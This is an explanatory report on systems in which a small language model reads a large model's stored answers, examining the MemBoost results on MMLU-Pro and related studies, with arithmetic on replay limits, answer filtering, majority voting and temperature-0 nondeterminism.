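# Can a small model that reads a large model's stored answers match or beat the large model?

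## What does it mean for a small model to read a large model's stored answers?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes computing time. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and models in everyday use have from a couple of billion parameters to hundreds of billions. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, but they also cost much more to run. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of output from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, at about one twenty-fifth of the price of output from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

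Services often pay a large model to answer questions it has already answered. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100,000 logged requests in which 18% exactly duplicated an earlier request, another 47% resembled one, and 35% were new. A service can therefore pay the large model once, store its answer, and let a small model use it when the same question or a similar one comes up. The *large model* is the stronger model whose outputs the service stores; papers often call it the teacher or the oracle. The *small model* is the cheaper one that reads those outputs and gives the final answer. The *memory* is the searchable store of past questions with the large model's answers, worked solutions or summaries.

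On several benchmarks, a small model with a memory has matched the large model that filled it, and *MemBoost* (Köster, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the small model scored slightly higher. These scores are harder to explain than the savings. They depend on what the memory contains and which questions are then on the test.

### One question, asked twice

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Of these, 83% have ten options instead of the usual four, and the average is 9.47. A script looks for a letter in the model's output. The score is accuracy, the share of questions on which that letter matches the *gold label*, the answer the benchmark counts as correct. When the script finds no letter, it picks an option at random, which will be right about one time in ten.

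Question 799, from the Business section, concerns a Ms. Chen, who buys a used car worth 1,650 dollars. She puts 50 down, then pays 1,840 in monthly amounts over two years, and the exam asks for the annual interest rate. The gold label is J, 14.4%. In the printed solution the charges come to 240 dollars on 1,600 borrowed, and a textbook formula turns that into a rate:

rate = (2 × 12 × 240) / (1,600 × 25) = 0.144

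GPT-4o took 1,650 as the sum borrowed, arrived at 15% and chose the nearest option, C, 15.2%. (The formula is itself an approximation. Solving the ordinary loan equation for the same payments gives about 13.8% a year, which is not among the options. "Correct", on a benchmark, means agreeing with the label.)

A service with an empty memory sits in front of GPT-4o and receives this question. Cheema and colleagues describe the steps most fully. An embedding model, a small separate network, turns the question into a list of numbers, 384 of them in their system, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. A database then searches for the stored question whose list is closest to the new one. The usual measure of closeness between two lists u and v is cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which reaches 1 when they point the same way. The service compares the best score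 with a threshold, 0.7 in TweakLLM and 0.95 in MemBoost. A score above the threshold makes the request a *hit*. Here the memory is empty, so the request is a *miss*, and the service *escalates* by passing the question to GPT-4o. GPT-4o answers C, and the user gets that answer. In the *write-back*, the service saves the question, its list of numbers and the answer for later requests.

A week later someone else sends the same question, word for word. The same text gives the same list, so the similarity is 1 and the request is a hit. The small model receives the new question along with the stored question and answer. Its cheapest option is to return C unchanged, which is called *replay*. This repeats GPT-4o's mistake at a fraction of the price, and a service that only replays doesn't need a small model. TweakLLM instructs the small model to rework the stored answer to fit the new request. A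 small model that redid the sum might catch the error, but it might also spoil a stored answer that was right. If the question comes back with 150 dollars down instead of 50, the wording is so close that the search may well return the old entry, whose answer is for a different loan.

The threshold only checks that the memory holds something similar. Designs differ in how they judge whether the small model can use it. In MemBoost, the small model reads the retrieved entries and decides whether to answer or escalate. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, have the small model produce three actions at each step of a task, and call the large model unless all three agree. Liu and colleagues use the probabilities that the small model assigned to its own tokens. They average the logarithms, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and accept the answer at 0.5 or above,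 which works out to a typical probability of at least 22% per token.

None of these signals guarantees that an answer is right. *Evolve* (2026) tested a two-billion-parameter model on 250 questions from MMLU, the older exam that MMLU-Pro extends, and the model gave a wrong answer with full confidence on 28% of them. An escalation rule based on confidence would not have escalated any of those questions.

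### Copy, adapt or reason

What the small model has to do with a hit depends on what the memory holds.

Suppose the store holds only final answers. The entry for Ms. Chen's car then contains the question and a letter, and the small model just has to copy the letter. This takes almost no ability, but it works only if the new question is the same as the stored one. Reordering the options makes the stored letter useless, and for a different loan, "14.4%" is wrong but plausible enough that the small model might copy it.

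A worked demonstration is easier to reuse on a different problem. It would show the 240 dollars of charges, the subtraction of the down payment and the formula with its numbers filled in. For a different loan, the small model has to keep the steps and replace the figures. *Agent Memory Distillation* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) builds a memory of this kind for tasks in which a model operates software. It splits each successful run of the large model into entries of three sizes. Workflow entries describe the overall plan, with placeholders for account names and file paths. Subtask entries keep a stretch of actual commands with the results they produced. Function entries record how to call one tool, and the small model sees them only after a call has failed. The paper includes subtask entries because plans alone helped little. Advice to log in before starting a playlist doesn't help a small model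 that can't carry out the login. In the paper's tests, the subtask entries contributed the largest gains.

The memory may instead hold source documents, such as a textbook chapter on instalment credit. The small model then has the facts but must reason with them. It has to find the formula among other material, recognise that it applies, work out that the down payment doesn't count as borrowed money, and do the arithmetic. A good score would also mean something different, because a textbook may contain things the large model never got right, while answers and demonstrations written by the large model include its mistakes.

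*Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2025) compares how much several kinds of text help small models on MedQA, a set of medical board questions. One question describes a patient with ulcerative colitis who has a fever and a rigid abdomen, and asks for the next step, which is a plain x-ray. The retrieved textbook pages contain the necessary fact as one sentence among many. An instruction written by GPT-5, the large model in this study, states the fact outright, puts the x-ray first and warns against starting with a CT scan. Five small models averaged 64.3% without any added text. Textbook passages raised that average by 3.9 points, and the instructions raised it by 10.6. Five worked examples by GPT-5 lowered it, but they were the same five for every question, so the result is stronger evidence against fixed examples than against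 retrieved ones.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found much worse results for documents. Given a passage known to contain the answer, a seven-billion-parameter model produced that answer on only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without help. Differences in testing probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Pandey used older models, compressed to save memory, and marked open questions by exact wording; looser marking brings the figure to about 21%. Alkiek and colleagues used newer models and multiple choice, where a vague memory of the passage can be enough to pick an option. Still, both sets of results suggest that giving a small model the right passage does not reliably lead it to the right answer.

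### Four older techniques

The arrangement borrows its parts from elsewhere.

Semantic caching is used to look up stored answers. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) describes a system that returns a stored response if the new request's similarity to a stored request exceeds a threshold, and otherwise calls the model. The plain version is pure replay, meaning the system returns the stored response unchanged.

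The idea of escalation comes from routing. A router picks one of several differently priced models for each request, or tries a cheap one first and escalates to a more expensive one if the result looks doubtful. An ordinary router stores nothing between requests, so a model still writes every answer from scratch.

The small model reads the stored answers through retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the prompt before the model answers. People usually write such documents, but here the large model wrote much or all of the collection, and write-back keeps adding to it.

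Reading a large model's stored answers is a form of distillation. In ordinary distillation, engineers train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", which permanently changes the student's parameters. Amazon Science's *Using teacher knowledge at inference time to enhance student model* describes an early intermediate method, in which the student goes through this training and then also consults a table of the teacher's past predictions on similar inputs. Adding the table improved results by an average of 0.45%. Most of the systems relevant here skip the training. Alkiek and colleagues describe their method as distilling into a body of text instead of into weights, so deleting the text returns the small model to its old score.

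### What moves a score before any memory is involved

Top scores on MMLU-Pro have risen well above those of 2024, when GPT-4o led with 72.6%. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured 89.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They also pooled the options of three questions into one list of thirty, so that ruling out a question's own implausible options no longer helped much. Gemini's score dropped by about one point, while the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, dropped from 42.6% to 25.0%. A good part of a small model's score on this exam therefore comes from ruling out implausible options.

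Scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 72.6% when the prompt showed five worked examples and asked for reasoning first, and 53.5% when it answered directly.

A stored answer can also differ by chance from what the large model would say if asked again, because the stored answer is a single random draw. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains in a study of repeated exam questions. A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. If a model puts 60% on C and 40% on J, it will answer C in 60% of attempts at temperature 1 and in about 69% at temperature 0.5. In theory it always answers C at temperature 0, but Thinking Machines'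 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still return varying outputs at that setting.

### What "matches the large model" can mean

Matching an "oracle" is less impressive than it sounds. Köster and colleagues use the word only to mean the stronger of their two models, which has 14 billion parameters and scored between 76.4% and 85.0% depending on the mix of questions. In papers on retrieval, the word has a different meaning. The "oracle" passages in Pandey's study contain the gold answer as a string of text, but they don't necessarily support it.

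A claim that the small model matches the large one also leaves open whether the large model sees only the question or can read the same memory as the small model. It likewise leaves open whether the test repeats questions that went into the memory or consists of *unseen tasks*, items that contributed nothing to it.

Sarukkai and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 household chores in ALFWorld, a simulated home that a model operates through text, and stored the runs. They then tested on 134 other chores, with GPT-4.1-mini as the small model.

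| System | Chores completed |
|---|---|
| Small model alone | 18% |
| Small model with the memory | 87% |
| Large model alone | 89% |
| Large model with the same memory | 94% |
| Small model with the memory and escalation | 96% (94% in an appendix) |

The full system beats Sonnet alone by five or seven percentage points. When Sonnet also has the memory, the lead falls to two points or zero, and two points is fewer than three of the 134 chores. The winning system also isn't a small model working by itself, because it calls Sonnet whenever the small model's samples disagree. Without those calls, the small model stays at 87%. Sarukkai and colleagues suggest that the stored runs carry information, gathered over many attempts, about how the simulated home behaves. Sonnet's rise from 89% to 94% with the memory fits that explanation.

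If a service runs the large model alone today, whoever pays for it may be right to compare the small model with stored answers against that. But a comparison of the two models themselves is fairer when both can read the same stored answers, because otherwise the small model gets credit for what the stored answers contribute.

These chores were unseen tasks. Kim and colleagues instead ran the large model, GPT-5-mini, on the test tasks themselves, built the memory from its successes, and then gave the small models the same tasks. On AppWorld, a set of errands across simulated email, messaging and payment apps, Gemma 4 E4B scored 24.4% without the memory and 54.2% with it, compared with GPT-5-mini's 50.0%. This measurement is useful to a company whose customers keep asking for the same errands, but it doesn't show how Gemma will do on an errand that GPT-5-mini has never run.

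## What happened when 2- to 4-billion-parameter models read a 14-billion-parameter model's answers?

MemBoost repeats questions much more than the AppWorld test did. The system receives 5,000 requests drawn from a few hundred exam questions, and its memory fills up as the requests come in. A two-billion-parameter model gets at most half the requests right by itself. With the memory, it scored higher than the 14-billion-parameter model whose answers it was reading.

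Köster and three colleagues at Aalto University in Finland and Tulane University in Louisiana posted the first version of their paper in March 2026. They presented a later version in July at *The Second Workshop on the Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models*, held in Seoul as part of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In the abstract, they make the modest claim that the system answers about as well as the large model while calling it far less often. They mention beating the large model only when they discuss the results.

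### The small model makes the decisions

MemBoost combines a memory, called the Associative Memory Engine, with a large model, the Oracle, and a small model, the Meta Controller. For each request, the memory looks up the three closest stored entries, with a similarity threshold of 0.95. Each entry contains a question and its answer, along with the question's dataset ID, its subject and the time of storage. The small model decides whether to pass the request to the large model and, if it does, whether the memory should keep the large model's answer.

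The design calls for storing high-quality answers, but a working service has no gold labels to check them against. The small model therefore has to judge their quality, even though it has just declined to answer the question.

The large model was Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its parameters compressed to eight bits each. Köster and colleagues paired it with each of three small models: Qwen3.5-2B, Ministral-3-3B from the French company Mistral, and Qwen3-4B. All of them ran at temperature 0 and could write up to 4,096 tokens per answer, which left room for step-by-step reasoning.

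### 768 questions and 5,000 requests

Every request comes from the Business part of MMLU-Pro, which includes the question about Ms. Chen's car loan. Köster and colleagues count 768 questions in that part, while *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), an unrelated study that uses the same exam, counts 789. Köster and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Many of these questions are calculations. When Wang and colleagues built the exam, they removed 263 of the 437 business questions in the older MMLU as too easy and replaced them largely with problems from a website of solved problems. A model that copies a stored answer letter skips the arithmetic, so a model that is bad at arithmetic can gain a lot from a memory on this exam.

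Köster and colleagues generated Zipf streams to imitate a service where some questions are more popular than others. They drew the question of popularity rank k with probability proportional to 1/k^α, so a larger α concentrates the requests on fewer questions. For every 100 requests for the most popular question, the tenth most popular gets about 16 at α = 0.8, about 8 at α = 1.1, and about 4 at α = 1.4.

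Because there are only 768 questions, at least 4,232 of the 5,000 requests must repeat an earlier one, whatever the value of α. The formula gives expected repeat shares of about 86%, 89% and 93% for the three streams, compared with 18% exact duplicates in the logged traffic that Liu and colleagues cite. Köster and colleagues also want the system to handle near-duplicates, but they used the exam questions unaltered, so the only near-duplicates in the streams are questions that happen to resemble one another.

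### The scores

The table gives the percentage of requests that each system answered correctly.

| System | α = 0.8 | α = 1.1 | α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone (Qwen3-14B) | 76.4 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B alone | 50.0 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| MemBoost with Qwen3.5-2B | 76.7 | 81.8 | 87.4 |
| Ministral-3-3B alone | 53.8 | 46.4 | 38.2 |
| MemBoost with Ministral-3-3B | 76.2 | 79.7 | 85.0 |
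| Qwen3-4B alone | 74.5 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| MemBoost with Qwen3-4B | 76.1 | 79.8 | 85.0 |

These scores count requests, so a question that arrives 300 times counts 300 times. This is why scores differ between columns even for the models without a memory. The most popular questions happened to be ones that Qwen3-14B could answer and the two weakest models mostly couldn't.

With Ministral-3-3B or Qwen3-4B, the system matched the large model or scored up to 0.3 points below it. This was a large improvement for Ministral, which gained 46.8 points at α = 1.4. Qwen3-4B had much less room to improve because by itself it scored only 1.9 to 4.5 points below the large model.

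Only the system with Qwen3.5-2B scored higher than the large model, by 0.3, 1.9 and 2.4 points, and Qwen3.5-2B was the weakest of the three small models when used alone. On 5,000 requests, those leads are about 15, 95 and 120 extra correct answers. At α = 1.4, a single popular question could be repeated often enough to account for all 120.

It is hard to see why only the weakest model, Qwen3.5-2B, beat the large model. All three systems use the same large model and the same kind of memory. If reading stored answers were enough to beat the model that wrote them, Qwen3-4B should have done so too, since it is far better at answering the questions alone. Qwen3.5-2B belongs to a newer generation than the other two Qwen models and may follow instructions about stored text differently. But it is not obvious how a model that gets 37.1% of requests right alone could correct one that gets 85.0% right.

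The table also has no row for the large model reading the memory, or for a system that returns stored answers without any small model. The second comparison would have been informative and taken little compute. Because nearly nine in ten requests are exact repeats, such a system should score very close to the large model. If it did, the small model in two of the three systems would be contributing only by not making the stored answers worse.

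### What the system saves

Köster and colleagues describe the cost with a short formula. Let c_M be the cost of running the small model on one request, c_R the cost of searching the memory, and c_O the cost of a call to the large model. I_t is 1 if the system answers request t from the memory and 0 if it escalates. (The paper's first definition has 1 in both cases, which is a misprint.) Over T requests the total is

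C_T = Σ (c_M + c_R) + Σ (1 − I_t) · c_O

The small model and the search run on every request, and the large model runs only on escalations. A service that always uses the large model pays c_O every time. If the costs are the same for every request, MemBoost is cheaper whenever

share of requests answered from memory > (c_M + c_R) / c_O

As a rough illustration, suppose that cost is proportional to the number of parameters and that searching is free. Qwen3.5-2B then costs a seventh as much as the large model, and the system breaks even once it answers 14% of requests from memory. If it caught every repeat at α = 0.8, it would still send about 14% of requests to the large model. The total cost would be 0.14 for the small model plus 0.14 for the large one, or a little under 30% of the original. With Qwen3-4B, the total would be about 43%. More repetition can't bring the total below the small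 model's own cost, which plain replay would avoid.

Köster and colleagues plot the share of requests answered from memory, averaged over the latest 200 requests. This share rises as the memory fills in every setting, and it is higher for larger α. They infer the saving from this curve and the formula, but give no total in dollars or computing time. In the experiment, the small model and the memory used one Nvidia A100 processor and the large model used another, so the system occupied two processors where the large model alone would need one. An operator would save money only by giving the large model's processor other work or by sharing it among several such systems.

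They did measure latency, the time a user waits for an answer. The average over the latest 100 requests falls as the memory fills and stays well below that of the large model alone. Users with popular questions get the benefit, while a user with a new question has to wait for the search and the small model's decision before the large model starts. The paper shows memory use and latency only as curves, with no numbers in the text, so we can't calculate how much faster the system was.

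### The explanation from Köster and colleagues

Köster and colleagues attribute the win over the large model to the reuse of good answers. Once the memory holds a correct answer from the large model, later requests for that question draw on it, so the large model doesn't have to answer again and risk a mistake.

This would make sense only for a model whose answers to the same question vary. Köster and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to prevent that variation, and a large model that always gives the same answer to a question makes no new mistakes that a memory could prevent.

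MemBoost scores higher as α increases, which the paper attributes to the larger number of hits. But most of the rise comes from the changing mix of questions. Between α = 0.8 and α = 1.4, the large model gains 8.6 points with no memory. The systems with Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3-4B gain about the same, 8.8 and 8.9 points. Only the system with Qwen3.5-2B gains noticeably more, at 10.7 points, and memory may explain the difference.

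Elsewhere they are more careful, calling the results preliminary and the workload simulated, and recommending the system for services with a lot of repetition. They acknowledge that small models remain limited on harder requests even with retrieval, and that deciding what to store, and when, is a practical problem. They also warn about false hits, in which the memory returns the answer to a different question that looks similar. The experiment provides little evidence about that risk, since nearly all its hits could be exact repeats.

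### What remains undisclosed

The most useful missing figures are the separate accuracies on hits and misses. At temperature 0, the system should score the same as the large model on the requests it escalates, so the whole 2.4-point lead should come from requests that Qwen3.5-2B answered itself. It may have corrected some stored answers, or ignored the memory and worked out its own. We can't tell which from the overall scores.

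The write-back rule is also unclear in practice. Köster and colleagues let the small model decide whether to store an answer, but they don't report how often each small model did so or how many of the stored answers were wrong. They also don't say whether an entry kept the large model's full working or just the final letter. This matters a great deal for Qwen3.5-2B, which could check the working if it were stored but would otherwise have to redo the calculation. They describe the memory as holding "auxiliary knowledge" as well as past answers, but don't specify whether it contained any during the tests, so a reader can't rule out that gold labels reached it.

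For the search step, Köster and colleagues write that they embed stored question-answer pairs. If the list of numbers for an entry covers the answer as well as the question, an identical question does not guarantee a similarity of 1. With a threshold as high as 0.95, some exact repeats could then count as misses.

The settings table also omits whether the large model used thinking, a long private chain of reasoning that Qwen3 models can write out before they answer. The table shows that Köster and colleagues switched thinking off for the small models, but Qwen, the team behind these models, leaves it on by default. Qwen's documentation warns against using temperature 0 with thinking on, because the model may perform worse or repeat itself endlessly. If thinking was on, some of the large model's answers may have hit the 4,096-token limit before they reached a letter. The large model would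 then have scored below its real ability, and a small model reading the unfinished reasoning might have been able to supply the missing letter. This is speculation, but an entry showing that thinking was off would have ruled it out.

Köster and colleagues don't describe how they scored answers without a readable letter. The script by Wang and colleagues picks a letter at random in such cases. Small models tend to stray from a required format more often than large ones, so formatting errors may explain part of a small model's low score when it works alone. A stored answer in the right format would fix those errors without improving the model's reasoning.

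The settings list one random seed (the starting number for the random draws), and the table gives one score per cell with no margin of error, so each score seems to come from a single stream. A different seed could make other questions popular, and with weights this uneven, the large model's score could shift by more than the 2.4 points in dispute. Köster and colleagues also don't report each model's score with all 768 questions weighted equally. Those scores would have given readers a fixed point of comparison for the three columns.

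The paper links to no code, and the later version doesn't resolve these points either. With the large model's answers to the 768 questions and a log of which requests each small model answered from memory, a reader could trace the extra 120 correct answers to particular questions.

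## Can replaying a large model's answers ever beat the large model?

Köster and colleagues credit MemBoost's lead to the reuse of correct answers. Some simple arithmetic shows how much replay can achieve by itself.

Suppose question i makes up a share w_i of the requests, and the large model gets it right with probability p_i. If the service asks the large model afresh each time, the expected score is

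large model alone = Σ w_i · p_i

The first case is a large model whose answers never vary, so every p_i is 0 or 1. The memory stores the answer the first time a question is asked and returns it each time after that. Every user gets the answer the large model would have given, so the two scores are identical no matter how often questions repeat.

If the large model's answers vary and the memory stores the first one, that answer is right with probability p_i, and so is every copy of it, so the expected score is still Σ w_i · p_i. For example, suppose the large model gets a question right 70% of the time and the question arrives ten times. Asking the model each time yields seven correct answers on average. Replay yields ten with probability 0.7 and none with probability 0.3, which also averages seven. Unfiltered replay therefore has the same expected score as the model that wrote the answers,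 a limit this report calls the *replay ceiling*.

Replay doesn't change the expected number of correct answers, but it makes that number vary more. For a question that arrives n times and that the large model answers correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of correct answers is √(n·p(1−p)) with fresh answers and n·√(p(1−p)) with replay. At n = 300 and p = 0.5, that is about 9 requests with fresh answers and 150 with replay. In a stream of 5,000 requests, one such question could put replay three points above or below the large model.

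The ceiling also depends on how the large model produced the stored answers. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on MMLU-Pro with worked examples and reasoning than when it answered directly. Stored answers produced with worked examples and reasoning would therefore beat GPT-4o answering directly by 19 points, even without a small model. Similarly, in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) had a model with 405 billion parameters write training answers under elaborate prompts that asked for reasoning. Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on those answers, matched or beat the 405-billion model on some datasets. But the large model was scored without worked examples, so the better prompts behind the training answers may account for part of the smaller models' lead.

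### Does this fit MemBoost?

The explanation from Köster and colleagues, that storing a correct answer removes later chances for the large model to go wrong, leaves out that storing a wrong answer also removes later chances for it to be right. The two effects cancel unless something makes right answers more likely to enter the memory.

In MemBoost, the small model decides whether to store each answer, which might let the stored answers beat the large model's. But a storage rule can raise the score only if the large model's answers to the same question vary. Suppose the large model always wrongly gives 15.2% for Ms. Chen's car loan, and the small model doesn't store that answer. When the question comes up again, the search finds no stored answer, so the service pays for another call to the large model and gives the user the same wrong answer.

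The systems with Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3-4B roughly tied with the large model, as the ceiling predicts. Only the system with Qwen3.5-2B needs further explanation.

### Answers vary a little even at temperature 0

Answers sometimes differ even at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

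A server handles several users' requests in a *batch*, and the fastest order of addition depends on the size of the batch. The same question can therefore get slightly different token probabilities depending on how busy the server is. If the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick a different one, and everything after it may change too. Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

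Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batch size changes the leading token. In a model with half a billion parameters, going from one request at a time to batches of 32 changed it at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two tokens were almost tied. An answer has hundreds of steps, and 53.8% of answers to school maths problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Repeating a run at the same batch size changed nothing.

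Different wording often leads to the same final answer, so scores vary less than the texts do. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the score of one model that writes long chains of reasoning had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which is fewer than three of the 30 problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was between about 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. Running the models with higher numerical precision almost removed the variation.

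Some services' answers vary much more. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, sent the same exam questions to five models ten times at temperature 0. On 282 professional accounting questions, GPT-4o had a median score of 74.5%. It answered 57.8% of the questions correctly in all ten runs and 89.0% in at least one. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two figures differed by only 3.6 points. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own processors without the usual speed-ups, its outputs stopped varying.

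MemBoost's answers may have varied somewhat. It ran on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which vLLM ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at temperature 0 in five batch arrangements, and one of the five outputs diverged from the others at token 58. But MemBoost's large model had a processor to itself, and if it received requests one at a time, the batch size would have stayed the same. Köster and colleagues don't report the batch size.

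### Storing only the right answers

Where answers do vary, a filter can lift a memory above the ceiling. Imagine a perfect one, which stores an answer only if it is correct. Until that happens, each request for the question goes to the large model. The t-th request gets a correct answer if any of the first t attempts was correct:

accuracy at the t-th request = 1 − (1 − p)^t

For a model that is right half the time (p = 0.5), this gives 50%, 75% and 87.5% for the first three requests and 99.9% for the tenth. The average over all ten is about 90%.

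The formula applies to one question at a time, so using the model's average success rate for p can mislead. A large model that always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong also averages 50%, but filtering its answers gains nothing. Real models fall between this case and one where every question is equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution for 96% of them. Iyengar's figure from the measured success rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

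*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* shows that a filter may improve a stronger model's accuracy only slightly. Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM asked Qwen2.5-72B each question of an exam ten times at temperature 0.3. The model gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 15% of the questions, and gave inconsistent answers on only about 4%. Getting all the inconsistent ones right would have raised its average from 82.6% to about 85%. The possible gain for GPT-4o on the accounting questions was much larger, at 14.5 points.

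A perfect filter also requires the right answers, which in practice means gold labels. It can make guessing look accurate. A program that picks one of ten options at random has a 65% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries, and the filter would keep that answer.

A service without labels has to use an imperfect filter. Let a be the chance that it accepts a right answer and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The stored answer is then right with probability

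π = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The filter multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/b, so it helps whenever a is larger than b. If a equals b, then π equals p, and the memory is back at the replay ceiling. With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the stored answer is right 75% of the time.

The score approaches π gradually, because users get fresh answers until the filter accepts one. The chance of acceptance at each attempt is s = pa + (1 − p)b, which gives

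accuracy at the t-th request = π − (π − p)(1 − s)^(t−1)

In the example, accuracy rises from 50% to 65% and then 71%, and levels off at 75%. It averages 71% over ten requests, compared with 90% for the perfect filter. More requests won't raise it above 75%, because the memory no longer queries the large model.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this kind of limit in programming. They let models try a problem repeatedly until a solution passed a set of tests, then checked the accepted solutions with a more thorough set. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the first tests. Some couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

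Hard questions cause the most trouble in a memory too. If the large model answers a question correctly only 10% of the time, an answer that passes the filter from the example has a 25% chance of being right. That is better than a fresh answer, but the stored answer is still probably wrong, and the memory will repeat it until someone deletes it.

In MemBoost, the small model is the filter. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models which solve problems better generally also judge solutions better, that models gain little from checking their own work, and that a judge from another model family often helps more. The gain shrinks as the two models' solutions become more alike. On that evidence, Ministral should have been a more useful filter for a Qwen model's answers than Qwen3.5-2B, since the two have similar scores alone and Ministral comes from another company. The opposite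 happened, which makes selective storage a less likely source of the lead.

Asking the judge several times may not help either. Suppose right answers pass each check 90% of the time. Among wrong answers, 60% are plausible and pass 60% of the time, and the rest pass 10% of the time. One check then accepts 40% of wrong answers. A majority vote over very many checks accepts all the right answers, but also the plausible 60% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right (p = 0.5), the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 69% to 62.5%. Iyengar proves that, in general, extra checks do harm when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real judging models met this condition on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

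### Letting several stored answers vote

A memory can also keep several answers to each question and return the most common one. This needs no judge. If a question has only one tempting wrong answer, three stored answers give a correct majority with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each answer has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, a majority vote of three independent answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right about 75% of the time. At p = 0.4, a vote of three lowers accuracy to 35.2%. If the large model gives the right answer for Ms. Chen's loan 40% of the time and the wrong answer, 15.2%, the other 60%, the vote becomes more likely to return the wrong answer as the memory collects more answers.

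When the errors are scattered, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. If it comes up 40% of the time and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, a large enough vote will almost always pick it. With enough votes, voting therefore helps on questions where the right answer is the model's most frequent one, and hurts on questions where the model is sometimes right but gives a particular wrong answer more often. If the model's answers never vary, voting changes nothing.

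The repeated exam in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* can be used to estimate the gain from choosing the most common of several answers. For Qwen2.5-72B at temperature 1, single answers were right 82.3% of the time on average, and the most common of ten answers was right on about 83% of questions, with ties counted in the model's favour. Llama-3-8B, a much less consistent model, went from 42.8% to about 57%. But lowering its temperature to 0.3 gave 59.0% with single answers, so a service could get the benefit without storing ten answers.

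Low temperature and voting have nearly the same effect when the model answers with a letter straight away, because both favour the most probable letter. They can differ when the model reasons first, because many chains of reasoning may lead to the same answer, and the single chain the model writes at temperature 0 may not be one of them. A vote over varied chains can then beat the temperature-0 answer. Iyengar finds that majority voting raises Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH to about 43%, from 27% for single attempts. At least one attempt is correct on 98% of the problems, so on more than half of them a correct answer appears but loses the vote.

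Voting also delays the savings. A memory that holds five answers per question needs five calls to the large model, while replay needs only one. A question that arrives only three times never collects all five answers.

### Models that outperform the experts they copy

Earlier research on training had found a similar limit and a similar way past it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model trained to imitate several experts can outperform the best of them. It assumes unlimited data and experts who contribute equally to every kind of input. Under those assumptions, a perfect imitator reproduces the average of the experts' answers. It copies their mistakes, as replay does, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's.

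Lowering the temperature changes this, because the model is then more likely to give the answer with the most support among the experts. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess with 50-million-parameter models. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to 0, both played at a rating of around 1500. The advantage came mainly from positions where individual players blundered in different ways but the majority chose a good move. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer individual errors to average out.

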